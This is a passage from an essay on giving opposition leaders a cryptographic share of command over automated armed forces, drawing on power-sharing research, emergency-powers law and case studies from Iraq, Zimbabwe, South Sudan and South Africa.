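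It is hard to tell cause from effect in any of this work. Jarstad and Nilsson argue that military concessions require substantial sacrifices, so leaders who make them show that they are serious about peace. If so, the agreement may partly reflect peaceful intentions that would have produced peace anyway. A president who willingly gave the opposition a share of command would send a similar signal, but the arrangement has to restrain a president who opposes it.

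The explanation for why military power-sharing helps is a more serious obstacle to using these results. Bell and colleagues report that researchers mostly see it as a security guarantee, because the weaker side keeps some troops under its command or gets a stake in the new force, and so can still defend itself if the deal fails. A reserved share offers no such fallback, because its holder can keep the machines from attacking but has no troops to send if the government finds other machines.

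Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm (2017) studied whether power-sharing helps democracies survive, a question much closer to the purpose of command shares. Using data on democracies worldwide from 1975 to 2015, they compared three types of institution. Inclusive institutions guarantee groups a place in government, for example through quotas or mutual vetoes. Dispersive ones, such as federalism, give power to regions. Constraining ones, such as independent courts, limit what anyone in power can do. Inclusive institutions helped democracies survive only in countries that had recently had a civil conflict, and dispersive ones made democracies in those countries less stable. Constraining institutions helped democracies survive both in those countries and in countries without a recent civil conflict.

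A reserved share seems both inclusive and constraining, because it guarantees the opposition a place and a veto but is meant to limit the executive. The study gives little reason to expect a benefit in a country without a recent war if the form matters more, though its results are encouraging if the purpose does. The data cannot show which reading is right, because no country in them had such a rule, and courts differ from an opposition leader in ways that could easily matter, above all in having less to gain from refusing.

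### Coups by rivals with troops

Power-sharing can end a civil war but make a coup more likely. Peter White found that the risk of a coup doubles in the year after a civil war peace agreement, according to De Bruin's *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings*. Even so, a coup remains unlikely in any given year in most countries.

De Bruin describes two ways this happens. The first begins with the government's own soldiers, who may lose jobs, promotions or status when former enemies join them. In Burundi, plans to bring Hutus into a largely Tutsi army provoked two coup attempts in 2001. One officer objected that the change would throw Tutsi soldiers "out into the street".

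Former rebels brought into government may also stage a coup. A successful coup requires access to the centre of government and enough force to hold it, and power-sharing can give them both. Guinea-Bissau's peace agreement of November 1998 gave rebels under the former army chief Ansumane Mané half of the ministries. President João Bernardo Vieira then delayed disarming his presidential guard, and the former rebels overthrew him in 1999.

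Philip Roessler's work on sub-Saharan Africa explains why leaders often refuse to risk including rivals. Using data from independence to 2005, he compared ethnic groups whose members held posts in the central government with groups that the ruler had excluded. The excluded groups were less likely to carry out a coup but more likely to start a civil war. Rulers who feared a coup by armed colleagues in the capital accepted a greater risk of rebellion farther away. On this account, including a rival is dangerous because both sides are armed and neither can be sure that the other will not strike first.

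Most of that danger would be absent if the rival had only a reserved share. An opposition leader cannot seize the palace by refusing an order, and the president would not need to strike first for fear that the leader was about to move troops. Roessler's finding is an argument against giving opposition leaders their own units or letting them issue orders, and it supports the decision to keep those powers out of the share.

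The reaction De Bruin describes among government soldiers is a better guide. A president and senior officers would also lose authority if command were shared, and White's result covers the period just after an agreement, when people who stand to lose from it can still prevent the change.

An opposition veto over the use of force could help a coup if the state still had human soldiers. Suppose some officers who favoured the opposition marched on the presidential palace, and the veto holder refused to let nearby automated units stop them. The refusal would matter only if the plotters had human troops, so this risk should be greatest while an army is only partly automated. During that period, it would be safer to let the government use machines to defend a short list of fixed sites, such as the palace and the parliament, without the opposition's consent, provided that the machines could not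 leave those sites or be used against the people who work in them.

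## Emergencies, silence and delay

A missing signature can mean that the opposition leader has refused, is out of reach or wants another hour to read the order. The rules of a command-share scheme have to set out in advance what happens then. Shooting down incoming missiles should probably require no opposition consent and a planned strike abroad should require only a short wait, but sending forces into the capital should require actual consent. Writing these rules is easier than stopping a president from passing off a deployment in the capital as urgent defence of the country.

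### Three rules for a missing signature

A consent rule bars the forces from acting without the holder's signature. A waiting rule lets them act once a set time, say 24 hours, has passed without a refusal. An expiry rule lets them act at once, but their authority lapses after perhaps six hours unless the holder agrees to extend it.

The consent rule is the easiest to build, because a weapon only has to check for a signature. But the order fails if someone jams the communications link or arrests the person who must sign.

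A rule that lets an order proceed unless a holder refuses within a set time is much easier to cheat than one that requires the holder's signature. A drone can check a signature, but it has no comparable way to confirm that nobody has refused. A government that controlled the radio link could hold back a refusal until the time ran out, or send the request to a phone it had just disconnected. If the waiting period started only when the holder's device signed a receipt, the holder could block the order by never opening the message. An independent office could instead certify that the holder received the request and did not refuse, but the government would then have a strong incentive to take control of that office.

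A president could evade an expiry rule by issuing a new order every six hours. Engineers could make the weapons reject a second order for the same operation, but the president might then send different weapons or rename the operation. Someone also has to decide what the machines do when their authority expires, since a robot guarding a hospital shouldn't leave it unprotected.

The table shows who gains from each rule in three situations.

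| Rule | Incoming missiles | Planned strike abroad | Forces sent into the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The attacker, if the holder is slow or dead | The opposition, which gets a veto over foreign policy | The opposition, which can stop a seizure but also a lawful rescue |
| Waiting | The attacker, whose missiles land first | The opposition, which gets a day to object | A government that can silence the holder |
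| Expiry | The defender | The president, who can start a war before anyone else decides | The president, who may need only a few hours |

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. Interceptors used against incoming missiles threaten nobody at home, so requiring the opposition's consent to launch them would add very little protection against a coup. It would also give an enemy a reason to kill the opposition's key holder or jam their communications before attacking. A counterattack on the country that fired the missile is a separate decision and could have its own key.

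A strike abroad usually takes weeks to prepare, so waiting another day does little harm unless the target moves or someone leaks the plan. The expiry rule favours the president more than it seems to, because the enemy may have retaliated by the time he needs the holder's consent. A holder who refused would then be calling off forces under fire. Under the waiting rule, the elected government keeps the final decision if a refusal only makes the president wait out the full period. If a refusal stops the strike, the holder has a full veto, and the president can act without consent only when the holder doesn't reply in time.

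Six hours may be long enough for forces in the capital to arrest the legislators and the person whose consent the president would need once the six hours end. Of the three rules, only a consent rule works in time to prevent this. It could leave parliament undefended against a mob, so a state would still need the exception for machines that cannot leave the sites they guard.

### The sixty-day clock in the Iran war

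The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is an expiry rule for human armed forces. It requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them into hostilities, and it limits fighting that Congress has not approved to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The limit had very little effect on the war with Iran in 2026.

The fighting began on February 28, which put the deadline at May 1. The administration argued that a ceasefire on April 7 had stopped the countdown, and on May 1 the president wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated". Attacks and an American blockade of Iranian ports continued, according to The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?*, and legal experts doubted that his argument would survive in court.

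Congress then used another part of the 1973 law, which says that the two chambers can order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. The House passed one on June 3, and the Senate followed on June 23 by 50 votes to 48. East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026) reports that four Republicans voted for it, one Democrat against, and two Republicans were absent. It was the Senate Democrats' tenth attempt, and it succeeded partly because a senator returned from campaigning for governor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate rebukes Iran war with largely symbolic resolution*.

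No earlier concurrent resolution under the 1973 law had passed both chambers. DeCamp (2026) points out in *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution To End Iran War* that Congress had passed joint resolutions, which do go to the president, but Trump vetoed the 2019 resolution on the war in Yemen. The administration considers concurrent resolutions of this kind unconstitutional, and the *Chadha* ruling against legislative vetoes gives it a respectable argument. The day after the Senate vote, a joint resolution failed after two Republicans changed sides following an angry lunch with the president.

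American military action resumed on July 7, two weeks after both chambers told the president to stop. By July 23 the United States had struck Iran 12 nights in a row. That day the House passed another resolution by 214 to 208 and the Senate rejected a separate one by 47 to 49, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, argued that the 60-day period began in July, when he first heard the administration call the conflict a war, as IBTimes UK's *'The Clock Is Ticking'* reports. Even by his count, it ended in early September. On September 24 the Senate rejected another measure, with one new Republican in favour, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026).

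The limit was weak because the president decided whether the clock was running, and because the forces could keep operating after it ran out. An expiry date inside a signed order would address the second weakness. A drone whose authority ended on May 1 would reject new targets on May 2, no matter what the president had written to Congress. A fixed calendar date, with no pause for ceasefires, would also prevent disputes over when the clock started.

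Who had to act when the time ran out would matter just as much. Opponents of the Iran war needed a majority in both chambers to pass anything, and two thirds of each to override a veto. If continuing the war had required an opposition leader's signature, the president would have had to persuade one to sign, and his opponents would not have needed to act.

But a hard stop can be dangerous if the enemy keeps fighting. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, makes a similar complaint about Poland's constitution, which allows a 90-day emergency and one 60-day extension. After that, the legal emergency must end even if the danger continues. Ackerman calls such a gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness". A government that believed a software timer was making it lose a war would tell its engineers to remove the timer, and many people would support it.

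### Emergency bodies in Germany and Sweden

German law requires broad support to declare a wartime emergency. Under Article 115a of the constitution (English translation published by Legislationline), the government may ask the Bundestag, the elected chamber, to declare a "state of defence" if the country is under armed attack or faces an imminent one. The motion needs two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Command of the armed forces then passes to the chancellor.

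After the 2025 election, the governing parties, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, held 328 of 630 seats. If every member had voted, they would have been 92 votes short of a two-thirds majority. To make up the difference, the government would have needed either the AfD or both the Greens and the Left.

If the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, a Joint Committee can decide by the same two-thirds rule. *Funktionsweise des Parlaments in Kriegszeiten* (2025), by the Bundestag's research service, describes the committee, which has 32 members from the Bundestag in proportion to party strength and one from each of the 16 states, 48 in all. Federal ministers may not sit on it, and in peacetime the government must tell it about plans for a state of defence. The party nominations in the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Gemeinsamen Ausschusses gemäß Artikel 53a des Grundgesetzes* (2025) gave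 the governing parties 17 of the 32 Bundestag seats (CDU/CSU 11, SPD 6) and the opposition 15 (AfD 8, Greens 4, Left 3).

When all 48 members vote, a decision needs 32 votes. The government could get 32 without any opposition member of the Bundestag if 15 of the 16 state representatives agreed. The opposition's 15 members could block a decision if two state representatives joined them. The rule is a substantial check in practice, because other parties help to govern some states, but it guarantees the opposition less than a reserved share would.

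If an attack has already begun and none of these bodies can decide at once, the constitution treats the state of defence as having started when the attack did. A vote is always required when the government only expects an attack. This distinction is sensible for an automated force too, because a president can invent a threat more easily than an invasion.

Ending a state of defence is easier than starting one, since ordinary majorities in the two chambers can do it at any time. But a government with a majority in the Bundestag could refuse to end it, and a Bundestag whose term would have expired stays in office until six months after the emergency ends. A governing party that expected to lose an election could therefore gain by prolonging a war, which makes the two-thirds vote required to start a state of defence especially important.

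All of this concerns attack from outside. Against an armed uprising, Article 87a lets the federal government decide alone to send soldiers to support the police, although it must withdraw them if the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. If the governing party controls the Bundestag, only the Bundesrat is likely to make that demand. The opposition therefore has much less say over soldiers at home than over a foreign war, although a safeguard against one party seizing power requires it to have more say at home.

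Sweden's War Delegation can replace the country's parliament, the Riksdag. According to the Riksdag's *The War Delegation*, it consists of the Speaker and 50 members appointed by the Riksdag for each electoral period. In 2022 the Riksdag chose them from party nominations. When war threatens, the prime minister and at least six members of the Advisory Council on Foreign Affairs must agree to activate the delegation. The council consists of the Speaker and nine elected members, so six is a bare majority and need not include anyone from the opposition. Once the country is at war, the council alone decides whether to activate the delegation, after consulting the prime minister if it can. If the council cannot meet, the government decides.

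In the worst circumstances, then, the government can activate the body that replaces parliament, but it cannot choose its members. Either the delegation or the government can hand power back to the Riksdag without the other's agreement. Command shares could work the same way. The parties would name deputies long before a crisis, and either side could end emergency authority alone. The delegation also practises its role, and Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden's War Delegation exercised this week* describes a rehearsal during a larger exercise with the government and the armed forces. Holders of command shares who had never signed an order under pressure would probably be slow to do so in a war.

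Both bodies exist to keep a legislature working when bombs or distance prevent it from meeting, and neither signs orders to troops. They are therefore good models for choosing substitutes in advance, but they are poor evidence of how quickly politicians can approve a military operation.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ackerman wrote about a government's power to detain people on suspicion following a terrorist attack. He wanted to let the government act quickly without allowing the emergency to become permanent. Under his proposal, the executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was in session, or two weeks at most if it was not. A simple majority could then sustain the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require a 60 percent majority, the two after that 70 percent, and any later extension 80 percent.

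The rising threshold gives smaller and smaller minorities a veto. Ackerman expects this to make a president cautious from the start, because he will soon need his opponents' votes. The threshold also protects legislators who are afraid of looking weak, since they can support the emergency in its first weeks and later say they have done enough.

South Africa has a two-step version. Its National Assembly can begin an emergency by simple majority but needs 60 percent for later extensions. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without votes from other parties. It would have needed those votes if the threshold had risen to 70 percent.

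His scheme is much too slow to prevent a seizure of power. In the US Senate of 2026, Republicans held 53 seats, enough to sustain an emergency until the 60 percent stage, so the opposition's votes would have become necessary only after some ten to fifteen weeks. A state could shorten the steps for automated forces. The president and one colleague could act for six hours, but would need one opposition signature to extend that to two days and two signatures for anything longer. This might suit an operation against armed smugglers on a remote border, but in the capital the opposition would have to sign before the forces could act at all.

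The information rules in Ackerman's plan carry over best. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, and would also hold the chair. They would propose three candidates for chair, and the governing majority would pick the one it found least offensive. The executive would have to give these committees immediate access to all its documents, and the committees would report to the legislature before every vote on an extension. In a presidential system, the seats would go to the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls the legislature. Anyone asked to renew a command authorization needs this access, because otherwise the government would be their only source on whether its own operation was still necessary.

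### The emergency a president declares for himself

Any exemption for emergencies gives a leader who plans to seize power a reason to declare an emergency. Ackerman describes how the Roman Republic countered this incentive. In a crisis the Senate could ask the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, to appoint a dictator for up to six months, but a consul could not appoint himself. The consuls lost power when they declared an emergency, so they had reason to avoid it. Rome named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none of them overstayed the six months. Ackerman thinks the system would not suit modern politics, but the incentive is worth copying. For example, a president who wanted emergency authority over automated forces could be required to let the opposition chair the inquiry into how he used it.

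Ackerman would let a government declare an emergency only after an actual attack, not just a "clear and present danger", because he sees emergency powers as a way to reassure a public shaken by an attack. This requirement would also make an emergency harder to fabricate, though a government could still provoke or stage an attack. He doesn't expect definitions alone to restrain a president, who can easily find lawyers to stretch them. A command-share scheme has an advantage here, because engineers can build some limits into the machines.

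Weapon type is probably the most reliable of these limits. An interceptor designed to hit missiles high in the atmosphere can't be used to occupy a parliament, whatever the president calls the operation. The limit is much weaker for a small drone that shoots down other drones, because it could also attack a crowd. A government would have a reason to buy exempt weapons that also worked well for other purposes, so the opposition's engineers should have a say in which weapons are exempt.

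Territorial limits work well against a coup because the plotters have to control particular buildings. But the capital also needs defending, and a government could falsify a weapon's location. The limits therefore work best when they also depend on weapon type. For example, interceptors could operate over the capital without consent, while ground robots would need a signature to enter it.

Limits based on the type of target depend on somebody's judgement. A rule that exempts action against "armed attackers" is only as reliable as the software that identifies them, and a government that trains the software could make it classify protesters as insurgents. A simple physical test, such as one based on an object's speed and altitude, would be harder to manipulate.

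A time limit protects mainly against a temporary power becoming permanent. It would do little against a plot that takes only one night. A government can also readily argue that the time limit has stopped running or started over, as the Iran war shows.

The emergency exemption should never cover software updates or replacing the people who hold the shares. Germany's Joint Committee can pass ordinary laws in wartime but cannot amend the constitution, and its laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends. Without a similar restriction, a president could use one day of emergency authority to permanently remove the requirement for the opposition's signature.

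### Why an opposition might refuse, and what refusal costs

An opposition leader may refuse a reasonable order for selfish reasons, such as making the government look weak before an election. The leader may also want to extract a concession on something else, as the Serb member of Bosnia's presidency tried to do with the firefighting helicopters, or to avoid sharing the blame if the operation fails. A waiting rule makes avoiding blame easy, because the leader can stay silent, let the strike go ahead and then criticise it if it goes badly. Under a consent rule, the leader has to choose whether to approve the strike.

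Public blame should discourage some obstruction, since a party whose leader blocked the defence of a city would have trouble justifying it to voters. But many refusals would concern secret orders that voters never hear about. The holder's recorded reasons could become public automatically after a fixed period, unless both sides agree to wait longer. If the government controlled publication, it would release the refusals that looked foolish and keep the justified ones classified.

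Fear of blame can also make a holder sign a bad order. After September 11, Congress voted overwhelmingly for the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Ackerman all but assumes that a majority will back emergency measures right after an attack. A president would therefore be more likely to get the opposition's signature by asking for it that week. If authorizations were short, the holder could at least refuse the next one when people were calmer.

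*Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) gives a reason to think that opposition consent could make a government's threats more credible abroad. Its author, the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, starts from the fact that governments bluff in crises and their adversaries know it. An opposition party that wants to win the next election has good reason to attack a threat that it expects to end in an embarrassing retreat or an unpopular war. A foreign government can therefore conclude that a threat is probably serious if the opposition supports it, and has more reason to hold out if the opposition objects.

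In a 1999 article on disputes between 1816 and 1980, Schultz found that states were less likely to resist threats from democracies than from other governments. This fits his argument, but democracies differ from other states in many ways besides having an opposition. The Fashoda crisis of 1898 illustrates the mechanism more directly. A small French force had occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and Britain demanded that it leave. Leaders of the Liberal opposition publicly backed the Conservative government, and France withdrew. Britain also had a far stronger navy, so the Liberals' support does not fully explain the withdrawal.

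A published opposition signature on an order to prepare a strike might have a similar effect, but a secret one would have none. The signer would also need to be able to refuse with little penalty, because an adversary would learn nothing from consent that the government had forced or that the law presumed from silence.

The oppositions Schultz describes could only speak, however. If an opposition leader could block a strike, an adversary would learn from a refusal that the threat was empty, and might use bribes or propaganda to secure that refusal. This is another reason to give the opposition advance notice and a waiting period for attacks abroad, and to reserve its veto for the use of forces at home.

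## Sidelining: when the share is formal and control is elsewhere

An opposition leader can keep a post but lose all the influence over the armed forces that came with it, because the government runs the forces through another channel. Iraq, Zimbabwe and South Sudan each promised a rival of the head of government a part in security decisions, but all three promises failed. South Africa made a similar promise before its 1994 election and largely kept it. None of the four countries used cryptography. A split key would have defeated some of the tricks used in these cases, but it has no effect on forces that operate without the key.

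### Iraq: a council that nobody created

In Iraq's March 2010 election, Iyad Allawi's bloc won two more seats than Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's, but neither could govern alone. In November their parties agreed at Erbil that Maliki would stay prime minister and Allawi would lead a new National Council for Strategic Policies. The blog Musings on Iraq (2010) described a planned council of 20 members, including the leaders of the four largest lists, that would deal with matters from food and electricity to the military.

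Maliki got his half of the bargain at once, but Allawi's depended on later steps that Maliki's allies could delay. The negotiators had signed the minutes of a meeting, according to the PA-X Peace Agreements Database's *Erbil Agreement* (2010), and the Washington Institute noted that they had not published the formal text. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) warned that the deal did not seem legally enforceable and depended above all on Maliki's good will. In March 2011 Allawi accused Maliki of breaking promises about the council's role and refused to lead it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allawi backing away from Iraqi government deal* (2011). The parties never created the council. Repeated objections from Maliki's alliance were still holding it up that August, according to Musings on Iraq's *Iraq's Parties Argue Over National Council For Strategic Policies Once Again* (2011).

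Maliki meanwhile tightened his hold on the forces. He kept the interior ministry for himself and left defence to an acting minister. His office gave orders directly to army commanders, and the counter-terrorism units answered to him rather than to a ministry. In January 2012 the Congressional Research Service (2012) still listed the disputes over the council and the security ministries among Iraq's unresolved splits.

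Allawi might therefore have gained little even if the council had met, because its members could have discussed military policy while Maliki's office moved the troops. There had been a warning of this after 2006, when Maliki gradually took control of the body that the new council was meant to replace.

### Zimbabwe: a council beside the real command

Morgan Tsvangirai, the leader of Zimbabwe's Movement for Democratic Change, got further than Allawi because his council legally existed. He had finished ahead of President Robert Mugabe in the first round of the 2008 election. State-organized violence then spread through rural areas. Smith-Höhn (2009), in *Unpacking the Zimbabwe Crisis*, describes how the Joint Operations Command, a committee of the country's security chiefs, worked to reduce Tsvangirai's support. Tsvangirai withdrew from the second round.

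When the two sides negotiated a unity government, Tsvangirai's party refused to join unless parliament created a National Security Council. According to an American embassy cable reproduced in The Insider's *Mangoma thought Mugabe and Tsvangirai would have equal powers in NSC*, the party meant the council as a safeguard against more violence, and the bill "ostensibly" abolished the Joint Operations Command, which reported directly to Mugabe. The *Zimbabwe National Security Council Act, 2009* took effect on March 4, 2009.

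Mugabe chaired the new council and Tsvangirai was only a member, as Human Rights Watch's *False Dawn* points out. The security chiefs would not meet Tsvangirai to brief him, and several meetings were reportedly cancelled as a result, according to VOA. The council did not meet until mid-2009. Its second meeting was in early February 2010, although the leaders had agreed to meet every month, according to The Standard's *Mugabe yields to pressure over security council* (2010). The Joint Operations Command kept operating in the meantime.

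Mugabe lost nothing when the council failed to meet. The council could review security policy and recommend or direct strategic actions, but the army did not need its approval to carry out an order. If each order had needed Tsvangirai's signature, the generals would have had a reason to attend.

The arrangement did not keep Mugabe safe either. Constantino Chiwenga, who commanded the defence forces in 2009, led the coup that removed him in 2017. A president who keeps the opposition out of military decisions also loses people who might have noticed a plot against him.

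### South Sudan: a partner on trial

South Sudan's 2018 peace agreement ended a civil war between the forces of President Salva Kiir and those of Riek Machar. Africanews' *South Sudan postpones first general election from December to February* (2026) puts the war's death toll at more than 400,000. Machar became first vice-president of a unity government, and both sides agreed to merge their troops into one force. In 2026 the United Nations said the parties had not carried out almost half of the agreement's key provisions, including the merger.

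The lack of a neutral force mattered in the town of Nasir, where an army garrison had been clashing with residents. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Commission on Human Rights in South Sudan* (2026) says that monitors and community leaders had repeatedly asked for unified units to replace the garrison. In February 2025 the authorities answered that such units could not go to a hostile area. On March 4 a militia from Machar's ethnic group, the Nuer, overran the garrison. The government blamed Machar's party, started arresting its leaders and put Machar under house arrest on March 26.

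Machar's trial began that September. The special court had held 125 hearings by October 28, 2026, according to allAfrica's *Sud-Soudan*. Prosecutors accuse him of instigating an attack that killed more than 250 soldiers. He denies ordering it, calls the trial political and objects that one prosecutor openly belongs to Kiir's party.

He may be guilty, and a share of command should not give anyone immunity. But a government that only wanted to try a suspect could have let his party choose someone else to do his job. The Commission found that Kiir's party instead recognized a splinter faction and dismissed opposition officials, including governors. The cabinet and the legislature did not meet for most of 2025. Ugandan troops and aircraft joined the government's side, giving Kiir firepower that South Sudan's power-sharing rules did not cover.

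On September 21, 2026, parliament changed the election law to let Kiir dissolve the executive and stay in office, according to allAfrica's *Sud-Soudan*. He used the power the next day, removing Machar and four other vice-presidents. The road map to the election had always included an end to the unity government, according to ABC News' *South Sudan president dissolves transitional government ahead of delayed elections* (2026), so the dissolution was less of a surprise than Machar's arrest. But in November, with Machar still under house arrest, the election commission moved the vote from December 22 to February 11, which leaves Kiir governing for longer without the partners the agreement gave him.

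Unlike an opposition leader in a settled democracy, Machar had his own army, which gave Kiir a security reason to act against him that most presidents would lack. His case also shows how little a formal post protects its holder once the government has decided to use force, since Machar lost his even though he had troops.

### South Africa: joint consent before an election

South Africa's white minority government still commanded the army when it agreed to the country's first election open to all races. The government's opponents had good reason to fear that it would use soldiers to influence the vote. The *Transitional Executive Council Act, 1993* gave these opponents a say over the army until the first elected cabinet took office.

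Each government, party or organization that joined the Transitional Executive Council had one seat on it. The Council appointed a defence subcouncil of eight members, with no more than one from each participant. The subcouncil was to decide by consensus if it could, and otherwise with the support of at least 75 percent of all members, or six votes. Any three members could block a decision, so neither the government nor Nelson Mandela's ANC could block or carry one alone.

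The subcouncil's strongest power concerned the use of soldiers at home. The army could send units on crime-prevention or peacekeeping duty, or bring them back, only if the minister of defence and the subcouncil both agreed. If they could not agree, a Special Electoral Court decided. Commanders kept control of daily management and the routine defence of the borders. A command-share scheme that covers domestic deployment but leaves external defence to the government would divide authority in much the same way.

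Several clauses would have obstructed Maliki or Mugabe. The rule on joint consent applied from the start, even without detailed regulations, so the minister could gain nothing by delaying them. A third of the Council's members could demand a special meeting. Military forces had to keep the subcouncil informed about operations that might harm the transition, including planned ones. If a force claimed that a document was exempt, a separate committee of four could read it and make a binding decision about its release. The Council could appoint that committee only with 80 percent support, including the vote of every participant with its own army or police. A participant that left the Council remained bound by its promises.

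The Council's best-known test came in March 1994 in Bophuthatswana, a nominally independent territory whose ruler, Lucas Mangope, refused to take part in the election. His police and civil servants rebelled, and armed white extremists arrived to support him. The old South African army, backed by the parties it had once fought, acted against Mangope and restored order. Representatives of the government and the Council jointly told him that his rule was over.

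The Act let the subcouncil build a National Peacekeeping Force from the rival armies and police forces, but the force performed so badly in the townships near Johannesburg that the regular army had to replace it before the election. In March 1994 a judicial inquiry under Richard Goldstone reported evidence that senior police officers had helped to arm the ANC's rival Inkatha. The Council's policing subcouncil had its own powers of investigation, but it was Goldstone's investigators who exposed the officers.

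The arrangement's success depended partly on conditions outside the law. The government needed the ANC's participation to make the election credible, and it expected to share power afterwards. The army and the ANC had already agreed in April 1993 on principles for merging their forces, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform*. The arrangement also had to last only about six months. A governing party that wanted to cancel an election would have been a much harder test of the voting rule, and a single transition cannot show whether the rule would have held.

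South Africa's practice of giving a court the final say is worth copying for disputes over inspection, but not for disputes over the reserved share itself. South Africa could rely on the court because the parties had negotiated it as part of the same settlement. Where the government chooses the judges, it could use an appeal to act without the required signature.

### Which of these moves a split key would stop

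The table assumes that every domestic deployment of an automated force requires at least one opposition signature.

| Government's move | Where it happened | What the split key changes | What the government could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never create the promised body | Iraq | The machines stay locked until the opposition has its share | Run them on a "temporary" key of its own |
| Create it but not convene it | Zimbabwe | The government needs the holder's signature, so ignoring the holder gets it nothing | Collect signatures so rarely and so broadly that one covers months of operations |
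| Run a separate command | Iraq, Zimbabwe | Officers cannot give locked machines orders on their own | Use forces without the lock |
| Withhold information | Zimbabwe | The holder can refuse to sign until the government explains | Give a false explanation |
| Prosecute the holder | South Sudan | An arrest does not supply the missing signature | Recognize a friendly faction and give it the share |

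A temporary key is the most tempting of these workarounds because it would look reasonable. The machines might arrive in spring while the parties are still arguing about who should hold the opposition's share, and the defence ministry might ask to run the force alone until they finish. The governing party would then have good reason to keep arguing. Engineers should therefore deliver the weapons with no working key for domestic use, and the holders should create the first one together. Delay would then leave the government unable to use the weapons domestically.

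Access to information is harder to secure. The holder sees each order but cannot tell from a phrase like "protect the election office in the northern district" whether a crowd is attacking the office. South Africa's committee of four suggests a remedy, which is to let a few people whom both sides accept examine the underlying intelligence and report whether it supports the order.

Separate forces are the most serious problem, and a split key could make it worse. Suppose the army has 1,000 ground robots that cannot deploy in the capital without signatures from both the president and the opposition. The interior ministry then buys 100 robots without this restriction. If the president sends those 100 to parliament, he can withhold his signature, and the rule meant to restrain him will keep the army's 1,000 robots from responding. Human soldiers would help, as would machines that guard parliament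 and cannot leave it, but the surest protection is to prevent the second force from being created.

### What the inventory has to include

South Africa's Act covered official armies and any unofficial armed force that was "associated with" a participant and promoted that participant's objectives. This stopped a party from claiming that it wasn't responsible for a militia. A law on automated force should likewise define its scope by what a machine can do and whose purposes it serves. If it covered only "military weapons", the government could avoid the law by giving the same kind of robot to the police and calling it a patrol vehicle.

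The inventory should therefore cover the armed machines of the army, police, border guards and intelligence services, and of any of their contractors. For each machine, it would record the serial number, location, software version and the public key used to check orders. The opposition's holders would need the complete list, because a version without secret programmes would omit the machines that a plotter would most want to hide.

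One starting point is South Africa, where every military force had to submit a certified register of its personnel within 21 days and update it monthly. The subcouncil also had to ensure that each force audited its own weapons. Self-auditing is a weak point, because an officer who is hiding weapons will also leave them off the list. Inspectors should be able to compare the weapons list with independent records, such as the manufacturer's deliveries, payments from the budget, and purchases of ammunition and batteries. If a ministry reported 400 drones but bought batteries for 600, it would have to explain the difference.

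No lock can cover a police officer's pistol, and people with simple weapons committed much of the violence in Zimbabwe in 2008. But human police officers can refuse orders, so the scheme does not have to cover every armed state employee, as long as the machines outside it are too few to replace the people.

No domestic inventory would cover a foreign government's forces. Ugandan commanders controlled Uganda's aircraft, so South Sudan's opposition could not have held a share of command over them. The best available rule is to require the opposition's signature before the government may invite foreign forces to operate in the country, though this would be only a legal restriction and could not physically stop those forces.

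### Inspection and purchasing

Inspectors would not have to examine every machine on the register. If a fraction f of a large fleet lacks a working lock and inspectors test k machines at random, the chance of finding at least one bad machine is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

A 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad machine takes 29 tests if one in ten is bad, and about 300 if one in a hundred is. Inspectors appointed by the opposition would have to choose the machines themselves and arrive with little notice, or the ministry could prepare a few good ones for them.

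The inspectors' basic test is to send the machine an order that lacks the opposition's signature and watch whether it moves. They also need to open some machines and look for a second radio or hidden processor that could bypass the lock and control the motors. The search is slow, requires skill, and may still miss a flaw planted in a chip at the factory.

The calculation covers only registered machines, because nobody can draw a random sample from a warehouse they don't know about. Inspectors need access to factories, depots and accounts, and the people who work there need legal protection if they report unregistered machines. A secret force of any size would involve many engineers, drivers and suppliers.

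Purchasing rules have to apply to new systems before anyone can use them. The law could forbid the treasury to pay for an armed machine until inspectors certify that it has a working lock and appears on the register. Gifts from allies, leased machines, contractors' equipment and upgrades should have to meet the same conditions, because otherwise a ministry could avoid certification by acquiring weapons without buying them new. Attaching a gun to a delivery drone makes it a weapon, so each ministry should also have to declare large purchases of unarmed machines that could carry one.

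This would slow the army in wartime, when it may need thousands of cheap drones in a month. A reasonable exception would allow quick purchases for use abroad if the drones have the lock before they come home. A government could still exploit this exception by keeping the drones just across the border.

Finally, breaking the rules needs to have a consequence that does not depend on the government. If inspectors who find unlocked machines can only write to the minister, they are in much the same position as Tsvangirai waiting for a meeting. Under South Africa's Act, a direction from the Council or a subcouncil became binding unless the government or party that received it went to the court within three days. A similar rule could require the ministry to disable the machines at once and stop paying the supplier unless a court intervened. The inspectors should also be free to tell the public how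 many unlocked machines they found and who owned them. A president who has secretly built a private force might ignore a court order, but the force would no longer be secret, and soldiers, legislators and voters could respond before he was ready to use it.

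## Collusion: when the opposition holder goes along

A government that cannot bypass the opposition's share of command can still try to win over the person who holds it. Collusion means that the holder consents to an abuse, whether in return for a benefit, because of blackmail or threats, or because both parties want to keep someone else out. It may also develop slowly, as secrecy and joint decisions draw the holder into the government's plans. There is good evidence that opposition leaders support wars abroad in return for benefits, but much less about what they would do if a government were preparing to seize power at home.

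### Honest agreement

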